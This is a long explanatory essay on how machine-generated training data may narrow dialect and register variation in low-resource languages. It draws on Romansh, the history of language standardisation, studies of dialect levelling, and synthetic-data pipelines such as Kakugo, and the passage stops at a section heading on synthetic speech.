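# Synthetic data and the narrowing of norms in smaller language communities

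## Language varieties, norms and machine-made training data

Synthetic data is text or speech produced by a model or a set of rules, including machine translation. Developers use it to train AI systems alongside authentic data, which speakers produce without machine generation. In English, it supplements an enormous amount of human writing. Many other languages have little written text, so synthetic text can make up much of a model's training data in those languages. The system that generates the text then determines its dialect, its level of formality, and the manners and values it reflects. If the generated text consistently favours the same forms, models trained on it may lose others that speakers still use. Schools, print and government have pushed dialects aside in favour of standard languages before. Whether synthetic data has a similar effect depends partly on how languages vary and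 partly on how developers build models.

### One sentence in six varieties

A variety is any distinguishable form of a language. The word is neutral and covers village dialects, regional written forms and national standards. A dialect is a variety used in a particular place or by a particular social group. A standard is the variety codified in grammars and dictionaries and expected in schools, government and print.

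Romansh is a useful example because it has never had a single established standard. Some 40,000 to 60,000 people speak it, in the Swiss canton of Grisons. Five regions have their own written traditions, called idioms. In the 1980s the linguist Heinrich Schmid constructed a sixth variety, Rumantsch Grischun, as a standard by comparing the idioms and choosing the forms that the most readers would understand. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) gives the sentence "I didn't say that" in all six varieties. The speaker counts beside the sentence are minimum figures for the year 2000 from *Expanding the WMT24++ Benchmark* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2025).

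| Variety | "I didn't say that" | Speakers (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Sursilvan | Quei hai jeu buca detg. | 18,000 |
| Vallader | Quai nun haja dit. | 6,500 |
| Puter | Que nu d'heja dit. | 5,500 |
| Surmiran | Chegl vaia betg detg. | 3,000 |
| Sutsilvan | Quegl ve jou betga getg. | 1,000 |
| Rumantsch Grischun | Quai n'hai jau betg ditg. | nobody's natural speech |

Puter and Vallader, the two idioms of the Engadine valley, put the negative word before the verb (*nu*, *nun*), while Sursilvan, Sutsilvan and Surmiran put it after (*buca*, *betga*, *betg*). The word for "said" is *detg*, *getg* or *dit*, depending on the valley. The Rumantsch Grischun sentence shares its first word with Vallader and its *betg* with Surmiran, but does not fully match any idiom. Speakers of Sursilvan and of the Engadine idioms usually cannot understand each other at first, and many switch to Swiss German.

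Each Romansh idiom is itself a regional written standard. Around Imboden, for instance, people speak Sutsilvan dialects but write Sursilvan. Sursilvan is regional compared with Rumantsch Grischun, but it is still a standard that differs from how people in a village speak. A dataset containing all six written forms would therefore still miss much of how people talk.

A norm is a community's shared expectation about which forms, styles or conduct are right in a situation. Norms cover spelling and grammar, as well as how to address a stranger or how bluntly to refuse a request. Codifying a variety does not make it a norm. Rumantsch Grischun is a codified standard for Romansh, but most Romansh speakers have at best a passive knowledge of it and learn to write their own idiom.

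Norms also vary with register, the way people speak or write in a particular situation, such as a courtroom, a sermon or a text message. When Vamvas and colleagues commissioned translations for their 2025 benchmark, they found that the idioms were well standardised in news text, but that social media posts and transcribed speech left more room for the translators' personal style and regional background. A news corpus will under-represent regional variation even if every idiom is labelled correctly.

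Some communities have a stable division between one variety for formal use and another for daily life, which linguists call diglossia. In Arabic, the classic case, institutions use Modern Standard Arabic, while regional dialects dominate conversation. Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, a conceptual paper on dialect resources, lists Swiss German, Tamil and Haitian Creole as similar. Romansh fits only loosely, since its speakers use their idioms at school and at work as well as at home. In a diglossic community, most written text is already in the formal variety before any machine processes it. Zaghouani also restates a basic finding of sociolinguistics, that variation is not noise. A person's choice of form carries information about place, age, class and attitude, and a corpus that removes this variation loses that information.

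### Low-resource and medium-resource languages

A low-resource language has very little digital text and speech for training, and a medium-resource language has a moderate amount. Both terms describe data and not numbers of speakers. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, a Microsoft project for adding languages to existing models, put figures on the levels by counting words in FineWeb2, a cleaned collection of web text:

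| Level | Words of web text |
|---|---|
| Extreme-low | up to 5 million |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion |
| High | more than 100 billion |

The boundaries are meant as a rough guide. By this count, Icelandic has a strong web presence despite its small population, while Saraiki, with millions of speakers, has a weak one.

To produce online text in their language, speakers need schooling in it, devices, and a reason to use it when a larger language is available. English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers are under-represented, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026). In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the corpora, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated text that exist for them. The scores correlated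 moderately with number of speakers (0.456). Basque and Welsh scored far higher than their populations would suggest, which Massoud and Ahmadi attribute to institutional and community effort.

Malay scored only 24, although the index assigns it roughly 250 million speakers, largely because researchers file most data from the Malay continuum under the code for Indonesian, which ranks eleventh in the world. Labels can hide a variety even when text in it exists. The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a medium-resource language contains dialects with almost no text, because the total covers the whole language.

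Researchers use "low-resource" loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi found the label applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred to more than a billion speakers. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found that definitions took into account politics, money, expertise and a community's say over its own technology, as well as data. One of those papers applied the term to Quechua, which millions speak. For synthetic text, the relevant sense is a shortage of data, because that shortage leads developers to generate text by machine. However, the ABAQUS index credits a language for appearing in a corpus whether people or a translation system wrote the text, so synthetic data can make a language look better supplied than it is.

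### Where training data enters a model

A language model learns in stages, and each stage uses a different kind of data.

In pretraining, the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It picks up vocabulary, grammar and facts, along with how often each form occurs. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, it then trains on prompts paired with suitable responses and learns to behave like an assistant. In preference tuning, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and becomes more likely to produce responses like the preferred ones.

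*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents these stages for an open model from Swiss public institutions, whose developers used synthetic text in all of them. A corpus of translated web text made up 2.8 percent of the text in the early phases of continued pretraining and 5.9 percent in the last main phase. The instruction set had 3.7 million text examples, many with responses written by other models. For preference tuning, the developers collected responses from a pool of models and had a judge model score them.

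Which language forms a model loses probably depends on the stage of training at which synthetic data is used. The model may never learn a form that is absent from pretraining. Narrow instruction data could leave it able to understand a dialect but inclined to answer in the standard variety. In preference tuning, a judge that mistakes dialect for bad writing would steer the model away from dialect.

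### Four ways to make synthetic data

Translation is the most familiar method, and its direction determines whether a person or a machine writes the text in the smaller language. Zamir and colleagues translated English educational web pages into Māori and Chichewa, a language of Malawi, on a large scale and pretrained on the machine's output. Xu and colleagues translated in the other direction to make 30,000 training examples for Romansh, 5,000 for each variety. They had a system translate existing Romansh text into German, then trained Apertus to turn the German back into the original, so the model learned to produce sentences that Romansh writers had written. Both kinds of data are called synthetic, but only translation into the smaller language trains the model to imitate machine-written text in that language.

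**Free generation** relies on a teacher model, whose outputs train another model, the student. *Polyglot Teachers* (2026) compares three recipes: the teacher generates a new prompt and response from a few sample pairs, answers an English prompt machine-translated into the target language, or answers a prompt that already exists in that language. In all three, the teacher writes the response, so the student learns the teacher's version of the language. Speakers' own usage reaches the student only through the samples or the teacher's training data.

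**Rewriting** starts from authentic text. Zamir and colleagues had a large model treat each web document as a first draft, improve its clarity and structure, expand it where it stayed on topic and remove toxic material. This keeps the local subject matter but may replace local wording. A model that knows a dialect poorly can mistake a regional spelling for a typing error. Zaghouani gives an example from Gulf Arabic, where a common spelling convention changes a writer's *chinna* to *kinna*. The *ch* recorded a pronunciation that can't be recovered from the corrected text alone once *ch* has merged with *k*.

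**Rule-based conversion** turns standard text into dialect by substitution. Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, built such a converter for five regional dialects of Korean. A program first listed the forms that mark each region in authentic dialect text, with their frequency and "purity", meaning how far a form belongs to that region alone. Forms with a purity of at least 0.95 received full weight, those from 0.85 up to 0.95 a weight of 0.6, and the rest 0.3. The converter then swapped these forms into standard sentences, varying the number of changes per sentence to match real speech. Even when it made every substitution it could, the output contained less dialect than authentic text, because the list of markers ran out and the converter could not add features missing from it.

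Some projects mix the methods. In *Vuyko Mistral* (2025), GPT-4o extracted grammar rules from a text in Hutsul, a dialect of Ukrainian, and a model used retrieved Hutsul examples to convert standard Ukrainian sentences into the dialect. After filtering, this gave 52,142 additional phrase pairs. *DialUp!* (2025) moves further from real dialects by creating artificial ones. Its program alters the sounds, endings and words of a well-resourced language so that a model will cope better with related varieties it was not trained on. Such text varies a great deal, but no community has ever spoken it, so variation alone is poor evidence that a dataset represents any community.

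### Narrowing, convergence and error

Does machine-made text in a smaller language contain a narrower range of varieties, registers and values than exists among its speakers? And does training models on that text narrow the range further, first in the models and then among people?

Whether synthetic data narrows a language's norms depends on what it is compared with. Most of the Romansh text that is easy to find on the web is in Rumantsch Grischun, the standardized written variety. Good synthetic text in Sutsilvan, a regional variety, could be narrower than the speech of the Sutsilvan villages and still widen the range of a model's training data. Anyone who reports narrowing has to say whether they are comparing the synthetic text with the community's speech or with the existing corpus.

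Narrowing here means that a language's dialects drift towards its standard. For example, a model asked for Sutsilvan might return the Rumantsch Grischun sentence from the table. That sentence is good Romansh, so a reader who checked only the grammar would accept it. In 2026, Vamvas and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash did lean towards the better-resourced Romansh varieties. Zaghouani calls the process prestige drift when forms from the prestigious variety gradually replace dialect forms over repeated rounds of machine processing.

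Convergence happens between languages, when text in Tamil, Māori and Romansh all drifts towards the idioms, ways of building an argument, and assumptions about family or politeness found in English-language text. This could happen even if every dialect word survived. Conversely, a model could write a flawless national standard, full of local references, but no dialect.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, offer some early evidence on what text translated from English lacks. They pretrained small models on English text machine-translated into Indonesian and Tamil. After further training on a limited amount of native text, these models often outperformed models trained only on a larger amount of native text. This supports the use of synthetic data, but tasks that depend on cultural nuance, such as recognising toxic language, still needed more native text.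 That result is consistent with convergence but does not establish it, since a model can lack knowledge of one culture without having adopted another culture's norms.

A model that knows little Sutsilvan may produce words that no valley uses, but such errors do not necessarily make its text more uniform. Suppose that in 100 authentic sentences speakers use a standard word 60 times and its dialect equivalent 40 times. A narrowed corpus might have 95 and 5, while a faulty one might have 45 and 30, plus 25 invented words. The faulty corpus keeps the original ratio of standard to dialect words, and it would appear more diverse than the original by a simple count of distinct words.

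Zaghouani recommends several checks, including Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It would rise for both a narrowed corpus and a faulty one, so distinguishing them requires checking which forms became more common and which less. Errors can also lead to narrowing later. If a quality filter removes broken dialect sentences and keeps fluent standard ones, the remaining text has fewer errors but also less variety.

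### Four links in a chain

The worry that synthetic data could do to dialects what schools and print have done combines four separate claims:

1. **The machine writes a narrower language than speakers do.** This fails if the output, prompted or built with care, keeps the varieties and registers in something like their real proportions.
2. **Models that train on the text learn the narrower range.** This fails if authentic text elsewhere in training is enough to preserve the rest.
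3. **The output returns as training data.** Model-written pages go onto the web or into shared datasets, and later developers collect them. This fails if labels and filters keep such text out, or if authentic text keeps pace with it.
4. **Speakers adopt the forms and norms they meet in AI output.** This fails if people go on talking and writing as before, much as most Romansh speakers did when official texts arrived in Rumantsch Grischun.

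The four claims need different evidence. A comparison of texts can settle the first. The second requires a training experiment, the third an audit of what the datasets contain, and the fourth a study of people over time. Zaghouani describes the loop through the first three claims but does not test it.

They also do not all depend on one another. The first two are enough to cause a practical harm, a system that serves speakers of the standard better than everyone else. The third would make the loss cumulative through model collapse, the disappearance of rare forms when models train repeatedly on model output. The fourth can happen without the third, because a pupil who reads a chatbot's answers every day is exposed to its version of the language whether or not those answers ever train another model.

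## How standard languages displace dialects

A standard can displace a dialect in two ways. Speakers may stop using the dialect in some situations, such as at work, and eventually stop passing it on to their children. Or they may keep speaking it while its distinctive features disappear one by one, often replaced by standard or regional forms. Linguists call this second process, which makes neighbouring dialects more alike, dialect levelling.

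In classical Greece, writers used Ionic for history, Doric for choral poetry and Attic for tragedy. A common Greek, essentially the dialect of Athens, later replaced them, as the linguist Einar Haugen recounts in *Dialect, Language, Nation* (1966). Elsewhere, people have kept speaking their dialects for generations, even though everyone learns to read a standard language. Whether a standard displaces dialects depends on how it reaches people and what they gain by using it.

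### Haugen's four parts of standardisation

Haugen divided the making of a standard into four parts.

| Part | What people do | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Choose a variety, or a mixture of varieties, as the model | One agreed norm |
| Codification | Fix its spelling, grammar and vocabulary | As little variation in form as possible |
| Elaboration | Extend it to science, law, government and other uses | As many functions as possible |
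| Acceptance | Adopt it, at least within an influential group | A body of users |

Selecting one variety as the standard favours the people who already speak it. They gain prestige and, in Haugen's words, "a headstart in the race for power and position". Where an elite has its own way of speaking, that variety is almost always chosen. In France this was the variety of the King's Court, as Lodge describes in *Acceptance*, a chapter on the history of French. Several French regions had their own written standards until the Paris standard replaced them after the fourteenth century. The regional varieties survived as *patois*, the French word for local speech without literary or official uses.

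If several regional groups have similar standing, choosing one group's variety provokes resistance from the others, especially when the varieties differ greatly. Planners can then look for a dialect in the middle or construct a new standard. Haugen lists three ways to construct one: reconstruct a common ancestor, follow older writings, or combine the most widely used forms. These methods can produce conflicting results.

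Codification can never be complete, because speech keeps changing. Elaboration affects dialects more directly. Haugen, drawing on the linguist Heinz Kloss, describes a typical order in which a new standard gains functions. People first use it for humour and folklore, then for poetry and stories, then for serious non-fiction, and finally for science and government. Each step gives people a reason to use the standard instead of their dialect in another situation.

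Whether people adopt a standard language depends on what they gain from it, since learning it takes time and effort. A government can offer jobs and influence to people who master it, a church can offer salvation, and a nation can offer membership. Haugen thought a population might go for centuries without adopting the standard if social status depended on other things.

Fifty years later, *Dialect, language, nation* (Joseph, Rutten and Vosters, 2020) reviewed how the model had changed. Haugen came to prefer "implementation" to "acceptance", to stress the active work of writers, institutions and governments. In 1985, the linguists James and Lesley Milroy added three processes. Diffusion is the spread of the standard across regions and social classes, maintenance is the continuing effort to keep its privileged position, and prescription is the growing insistence on correctness, especially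 in schools.

Joseph and colleagues also criticise Haugen for treating standardisation mainly as the project of an elite. A variety can become the standard without anyone planning it, because it dominates legal or religious writing. In sixteenth-century Germany, spelling grew more uniform largely because of technical changes in printing. AI developers can likewise select a variety without planning to when they train on whatever text is easiest to collect.

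### School, print, work, migration and broadcasting

Schools reach almost everyone, and around 1800 the Netherlands introduced an official spelling and grammar for its national school system. In a study summarised by Joseph and colleagues, Rutten, Krogull and Schoemaker examined schoolbooks from 1750 to 1850 and compared several kinds of text from before and after the reform. They found that the new spelling had spread fairly successfully. However, people can adopt a national spelling and still speak a local dialect.

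Learning to read can also affect speech. Stuart-Smith explains in *Bridging the gap(s)* that children in working-class Glasgow learn to read through Scottish Standard English, and acquire a second set of pronunciations for written words and often a low opinion of their own. When young Glaswegians read word lists aloud, the spelling seemed to discourage stigmatised local forms such as *hink* for "think", but many of them replaced *hink* with the London pronunciation *fink*, which is also non-standard, instead of the standard form.

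Print gives readers in different places and generations the same model to follow. It can also change speech when people read aloud and begin to pronounce words as they are spelt. Haugen notes that most spoken standards contain such spelling pronunciations, though purists dislike them.

Work also gives speakers of a small language a material reason to give up their dialect, though they may switch to another language instead of their own language's standard. In the upper Engadine valley, where Puter is the local Romansh idiom, the growth of tourism has put speakers under heavy pressure to use German. Vamvas and colleagues note in their 2025 benchmark paper that few municipalities there still have a Romansh majority.

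When migration brings speakers of different dialects together, they adjust their speech to one another. In medieval Spain, this contact produced shared forms without a planned standard. According to Stuart-Smith, men who met during National Service in and after the Second World War may similarly have helped bring London consonants to Glasgow.

Radio and television then let huge numbers of dialect speakers hear a standard in their own homes, as Stuart-Smith points out in an essay on broadcasting and standardisation. In Brazil, researchers found that people who engaged more with television soap operas tended to use more standard verb forms. Viewers may have picked up the forms from television, or people who already favoured standard speech may have been more drawn to the programmes.

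### The belief in one correct form

Linguists explain why people come to regard their own dialect as wrong through standard language ideology, the belief that one uniform variety is better or more correct than the others. Reward and exposure do not explain this judgment. James and Lesley Milroy traced the drive for uniformity to "intolerance of optional variability in language", a phrase that Joseph and colleagues quote. People with this attitude assume that when a language offers two ways of saying the same thing, one must be a mistake.

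Uniformity has practical advantages in law, commerce and official documents. But Milroy (2007) argues that the long drive towards it has also led speakers to believe in a single correct form of their language. *Language ideologies and the consequences of standardization* (Milroy, 2001) defines standardisation as "the imposition of uniformity upon a class of objects". That definition doesn't require a school or a government, so it could also cover software that cleans and rewrites training text.

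The American linguist Rosina Lippi-Green puts more weight on power. Dumrukcic, writing about attitudes to English accents, quotes her definition of the ideology as "a bias toward an abstract, idealized homogeneous language". On this account, dominant institutions impose and maintain it, and take writing as their model. *The standard language myth* (Lippi-Green, 1997) examines how Merriam-Webster's 1993 dictionary chose its pronunciations. Its editors said they included every variant that educated speakers used, yet entries with three or more pronunciations were rare. The pronunciation editor gathered evidence from talk shows, interviews, news and weather reports, so people who appear on radio and television were taken to represent educated speakers in general.

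Lippi-Green also reports a study by Dennis Preston, who asked 76 young white people from southern Indiana to rank the 50 US states, New York City and Washington DC by how correct their English was. They placed their own region among the best. Mississippi came last, and they agreed more closely on its rank than on any other state's. They did not listen to any speakers, so they were ranking reputations. Educated speakers were judged this way too. The novelist Flannery O'Connor came from Georgia, and her teachers at the University of Iowa told stories about how impossible she was to understand.

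Some linguists object that the theory assumes all languages share the same social situation and pass through the same stages of standardisation. Researchers have since studied many languages besides English, and Walsh introduces eight studies whose subjects include regional varieties of French, Turkish and Chinese. A dialect's low ranking is evidence of prejudice, but it doesn't show that the dialect is changing. People in Mississippi, for example, may know what outsiders think of their speech and go on talking as before. To find out whether speech changes, researchers need recordings from different periods.

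### Swabian speakers in 1982 and 2017

Swabian is a dialect of south-western Germany with just over 800,000 speakers. In *The role of identity and mobility in reconciling individual and community change*, Beaman (2019) compared interviews with the same 20 speakers in 1982 and 2017. Some came from Stuttgart and others from the smaller town of Schwäbisch Gmünd. To compare generations as well as individuals, Beaman added 40 other people interviewed in 2017, aged 18 to 90. The interviews lasted about an hour and used the same questions in both years.

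Beaman calculated each speaker's dialect density from nine features of pronunciation and nine of grammar. For example, a speaker could say *glôi* or standard *klein* for "small", and use the Swabian diminutive ending *-le* or the standard *-chen*. In 1982 the two places were distinct speech communities. By 2017 the speech of the same 20 people had begun to converge, and in the newer sample the difference had almost disappeared.

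The results show levelling both within people's lifetimes and between generations. These speakers changed how they spoke as adults, although Haugen had described basic speech habits as almost immovable after puberty.

Beaman also scored people on a Swabian Orientation Index, using 12 questions such as whether they considered themselves "real" Swabians, whether they could make the local noodles and whether it seemed odd for a Swabian to speak standard German. Another index recorded whether they spoke Swabian or standard German with each of 13 kinds of people, from parents to clients. People who scored high on orientation used more dialect, and Swabians tended to speak Swabian with other Swabians.

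These two measures predicted dialect use better than traditional social categories such as age, sex and class. A z-score measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. In the model for the 20 repeat speakers, its absolute value was about 11 for orientation, about 5 for the choice of variety with different people, and below 4 for generation, education and sex. How far and how often people had moved house had no significant effect, although Beaman sees growing mobility as part of the cultural change that accompanied levelling.

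It is uncertain which is the cause, since feeling less Swabian may lead people to drop dialect forms, but losing the dialect may also make them feel less Swabian. Attitudes toward the dialect varied widely in the interviews. One man said his children were ashamed of Swabian and associated it with village life, while another was rather proud of it and thought it was cool.

For a conference poster, Beaman (2019) also tracked how often the 20 speakers used traditional dialect forms, colloquial words and standard vocabulary. They kept using Swabian in its traditional areas, while standard German expanded into areas of life they had encountered since 1982. A dialect can therefore keep all its old uses and still make up a smaller share of what a person says.

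Levelling can also coexist with a revival. In a later book, Beaman describes a "Swabian Renaissance" among younger, well-educated city dwellers, who use some dialect forms to express local prestige and belonging. A few emblematic forms might survive this way while less noticeable ones disappear.

### Television in Glasgow

Broadcasting is the closest older parallel to AI-generated text, because it can reach people who never meet a speaker of the variety they hear. In *Television can also be a factor in language change*, Stuart-Smith, Pryce and colleagues (2013) examined two London features spreading in Glasgow: *f* for *th*, as in *fink*, and a vowel in place of *l* in words such as "milk". The possible source was *EastEnders*, a soap opera set in London that drew about 18 million viewers a week.

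The researchers recorded 36 adolescents and 12 adults from one working-class district reading word lists and chatting with friends, and asked them in detail about their lives and viewing habits. By 2003, speakers used each London feature in about a third of the cases where they could have, and more often when reading. A project handout, *Some data on TV and accent change* (Stuart-Smith, 2007), gives rates for *f* of 46 to 66 percent in four groups of girls and boys.

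The best predictor of whether a speaker used a London form was the sound's position in the word, followed by participation in particular social practices among local peers, and then by strong psychological engagement with the television show *EastEnders*. Occasional contact with friends and relatives in England had a weaker effect, and liking London or its accent had little or none.

The University of Glasgow's *Watching television can be a factor in accent change* (2013) reports that speakers' accents changed only if they watched television regularly and became emotionally involved with the characters.

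Several other results count against simple copying. Participants found it very difficult to imitate the characters when the researchers asked them to. Stuart-Smith reports that the adolescents used the London consonants more than the characters did, and in different patterns. Vowels showed no link with television. For a third consonant change, *v* for the *th* in "smooth", the link with television disappeared when the researchers removed one unusually innovative speaker from the analysis.

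The London forms were not standard English, so the study is evidence about whether media can influence speech, not whether television spreads a standard. Stuart-Smith also points to evidence that dialect diversity in English grew during the twentieth century, when broadcasting reached almost every home. These results make it unlikely that reading machine-written text alone would change how people talk, though a chatbot might affect speech differently from a soap opera because it replies to its users.

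### Rumantsch Grischun in the schools

The planners of Rumantsch Grischun had to create a standard for several regional groups with no dominant centre, a problem Haugen had described. Some people had proposed using Surmiran, the dialect between those of the western valleys and the Engadine, but it has peculiarities that neither of the larger areas shares. Heinrich Schmid instead based the standard mostly on Sursilvan, Surmiran and Vallader, which left Puter and Sutsilvan with less influence.

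The new standard's promoters presented it as an addition to the idioms, for use by governments and institutions that had to address all Romansh speakers at once. It succeeded in that role, and the canton and the federal government still publish in it.

Serious conflict began when the canton tried to make the standard the language in which children learned to read and write. The cantonal parliament approved the change in 2003, partly to save the cost of producing schoolbooks in every idiom, and some municipalities switched from 2007. For parents and teachers, the standard was now replacing their idiom in the classroom rather than supplementing it. Vamvas and colleagues describe heavy resistance and a long debate. Opponents formed an association, Pro Idioms, in 2011, and over the next few years many of the municipalities that had switched returned to their own idiom.

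Rumantsch Grischun had Haugen's selection and codification and some of his elaboration, but it did not gain acceptance where that would have mattered most to the idioms. It was not the language of any group whose status people wanted to share. Romansh speakers could already use their idiom at school and at work, and they had German for wider communication. The standard therefore offered them no obvious reward, and enforcing it provoked opposition.

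After the dispute, official bodies kept publishing in the variety of Romansh that schools had rejected, though few people write it. Much of that text is freely available online, so developers who measure a variety's importance by the amount of text will overestimate this one.

### Standards for threatened languages

Romansh speakers could fall back on idioms with their own written traditions and schools. Speakers of a language closer to disappearing, such as Breton, a Celtic language of western France, may have neither. Haugen notes that French revolutionaries condemned dialects as a remnant of feudal society, and that the French census still did not count Breton speakers when he wrote. Schools in Brittany taught in French and punished children for speaking Breton. After the Second World War, most parents stopped teaching it to their children.

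Older people who grew up with Breton speak local dialects, and many never learned to read or write the language. Younger speakers mostly learn it in class. They use a more uniform variety, with new words coined from Celtic roots in place of French loans, and French often influences their pronunciation. Older speakers can find this Breton hard to follow, and some conclude that their own is bad.

Speakers of Breton dialects may face a double stigma, because French has more prestige than Breton and standard Breton can seem more correct than their dialect. Learners of standard Breton also face a difficulty, because it has neither the authority of French nor the local authenticity of village speech.

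A shared written form makes it much easier to print textbooks, train teachers or run a newspaper for a small language. The Basque academy laid the foundations of a unified standard, Batua, in 1968, and schools, publishers and broadcasters adopted it. In the Basque Autonomous Community in Spain, the proportion of people who speak Basque has risen since the 1980s, mainly through schooling. Many of these new speakers know Batua but no traditional dialect. Basque can therefore gain speakers while a smaller share of them speak a traditional dialect.

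Haugen gives two older examples of successful development. In the nineteenth century, Finns turned a vernacular with little written use into a full national language. In the twentieth, Jewish communities in what became Israel turned Hebrew from a written language back into a spoken one. A national movement supported the standard in both cases.

Codification is of limited help without that kind of support. Sutsilvan had no established written form until Giuseppe Gangale led an effort to create one in the 1940s. The spelling he introduced caused controversy, and Vamvas and colleagues report that Sutsilvan is still the most endangered idiom, with hardly any territory where Romansh speakers are in the majority. When a language is in that position, its complete loss may be a more immediate threat to its dialects than its standard is.

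### Norwegian and Swiss German

Norway and Switzerland have had universal schooling and a large printed literature for well over a century, yet their dialects remain in everyday use. Norway has two written standards. Bokmål developed from Danish, the written language of the country's former rulers. Nynorsk goes back to the nineteenth-century linguist Ivar Aasen, who based it on rural dialects.

From 1910 the Norwegian state tried to gradually merge the country's two written standards by bringing both closer to ordinary speech. It reformed spelling for this purpose in 1917, 1938 and 1959. The merger never happened, but the state had treated common speech as a model for the standard instead of an error to correct. Norwegians today use their dialects in parliament, in university lectures and on national television, so they do not have to give them up for a career in public life.

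Norwegian dialects have still changed, and in many areas forms from a nearby town have replaced those of the surrounding villages. This levelling requires contact between neighbours but not a national standard, so a local dialect can disappear even where dialects in general survive.

In German-speaking Switzerland, people of all social classes speak dialect in daily life. They learn standard German at school and use it for most formal writing, but speaking it to a Swiss neighbour brings no prestige and can seem distant. Many also write text messages in dialect, which has no official spelling. This fits Haugen's point that people have little reason to adopt a standard in speech if their social status does not depend on it.

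Both examples come from wealthy countries with strong local government, and their dialects belong to languages with secure institutions. Most speakers of low-resource languages have less protection. But the examples show that schooling, print and a codified standard are not enough to displace dialects from conversation.

### Conditions for displacement

Taken together, the cases suggest that a standard is most likely to displace other varieties when several of these conditions hold:

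- People associate the standard with education and success, and the dialect with ignorance or poverty.
- Schools, employers or officials require the standard and penalise the dialect, and people gain something by complying.
- The standard covers most areas of life, including new ones such as technical work, so the dialect has few uses left.
- Local identity has weakened, and speakers no longer feel that they lose much by giving up the dialect.
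- People regularly talk face to face with others who use the standard or have begun to adopt its forms, which neither print nor machine-written text can provide.

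## How synthetic text enters the data of smaller languages

Synthetic text enters training sets by design or by accident. Developers generate it when they have too little authentic text, and they can request a particular dialect and ask speakers to check the result. They also collect it, often unknowingly, from web pages, which include machine translations, bot-written encyclopaedia entries and pages made to earn advertising money. For collected text, they have to rely on automatic filters, which handle dialects badly.

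### A model built from a language's name

*Kakugo* (Devine, Sanni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline whose only input is the name of a language. Given "Javanese", for instance, it produces training data and a small conversational model for Javanese. The teacher model is GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The student is IBM's Granite 4 Micro, which has about 3 billion parameters and takes little computing power to run.

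The teacher writes prompts from three kinds of starting material:

- **Topics.** The researchers supply eight general subjects, such as "sciences", and eight tied to the language, such as the society of its speakers. The teacher lists 20 topics under each subject and 10 narrower ones under each of those, then writes three prompts for every entry. That makes about 10,600 prompts.
- **Scenarios.** The teacher lists 30 broad situations in which someone might use an AI assistant, expands each into 30 detailed ones, and writes five prompts for every situation.
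- **Existing texts.** The researchers sample up to 10,000 documents from FineWeb2. The teacher then writes requests to translate, summarise, improve or classify a document, or to answer a question about it.

The teacher model makes half of these prompts longer or more complex and answers all of them. It also translates 15,000 English conversations into the target language. A filter removes any translation that has less than 75 percent as many tokens as the original, or more than 25 times as many. These limits catch missing passages and endless repetition, but they can't catch foreign phrasing or the wrong dialect.

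A language name rarely specifies a variety. The project lists Egyptian Arabic and Najdi Arabic separately among its 54 languages, so the researchers could request some varieties by name. For Welsh or Yoruba, the teacher model wrote in its default variety. Speakers' own writing enters the data only through the sampled web documents, and some of those may be machine-generated too.

Students trained on the full datasets did better on average than the original Granite model on all five tests.

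| Test | Task | Languages tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | Answer questions about a passage | 34 | 9.9 |
| GlobalMMLU | Answer exam-style knowledge questions | 10 | 1.9 |
| SIB-200 | Classify texts by topic | 53 | 8.8 |
| FLORES, into English | Translate | 54 | 8.5 |
| FLORES, from English | Translate | 54 | 13.1 |

The first three rows are in percentage points of accuracy. The translation rows use chrF++, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 based on how many sequences of characters and words it shares with a reference translation. The model has to write in the smaller language only in the last row, where text scores higher if it resembles the variety of the language used in the reference.

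The gains were largest where the original model was weak. The score for translating English into Māori rose from 11.3 to 36.7, while the score for Bengali fell slightly, from 37.4 to 36.5. In 14 languages, the researchers also trained student models on smaller datasets of about 6.5 million tokens each, compared with 23 to 77 million in the full datasets. On average, every one of these smaller mixtures did worse than the original model at translating from English. Developers who want these gains therefore have a reason to generate a lot of text.

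Three members of the research team, one native speaker each of Galician, Javanese and Yoruba, also compared the two models' answers to 80 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. They usually preferred the new model.

None of this shows whether the student models kept a language's dialects or its speakers' ways of doing things. Devine and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not cover knowledge specific to a language or culture. They warn that synthetic and translated data can spread foreign cultural norms and "translationese", wording and structure that show a text was translated, and may erase a language's own nuances. They recommend working with the community wherever possible, and note that some communities may not want their language automated at all. However, the pipeline can run entirely without a speaker, and its cost of under $50 per language covers computing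 but not paying anyone to read the output.

### Adding examples from the language

Better prompts can bring synthetic data closer to real data. In *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages*, Anikina, Cegin and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of prompting four open models to write training data for three tasks in 11 languages, some of which have extremely little data. For each method, they trained smaller specialised models on the output and compared them with models trained on real data.

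The strongest results came from including target-language examples in the prompt and then having the generating model revise its own output. In some settings this narrowed the gap with real data to 5 percent. Good prompting also reduced the advantage of larger generating models, so a group with modest computers can produce useful data.

A 5 percent gap in task performance does not show how authentic the text is, because a model can learn to recognise the topic of a sentence from text in a single variety, particularly if the test uses the same variety. Developers have some control over which variety the generated text uses through the examples in the prompt. They could, for instance, use a few dozen sentences from a village newsletter instead of sentences from a ministry website. The revision step could work against that choice, though, if the model "corrects" local forms.

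Other developers try to make the content more local. Much of UPDESH, an instruction dataset for Indian languages, is based on Wikipedia articles in those languages. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to build synthetic pretraining data for Indian languages, used personas, short descriptions of imaginary people, to guide the generator. Its filters discarded fewer texts written with Indian personas than with English ones. Local context therefore seems to help models write these languages better, at least by the filters' standards.

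### Synthetic speech in Hausa, Chichewa and Dholuo

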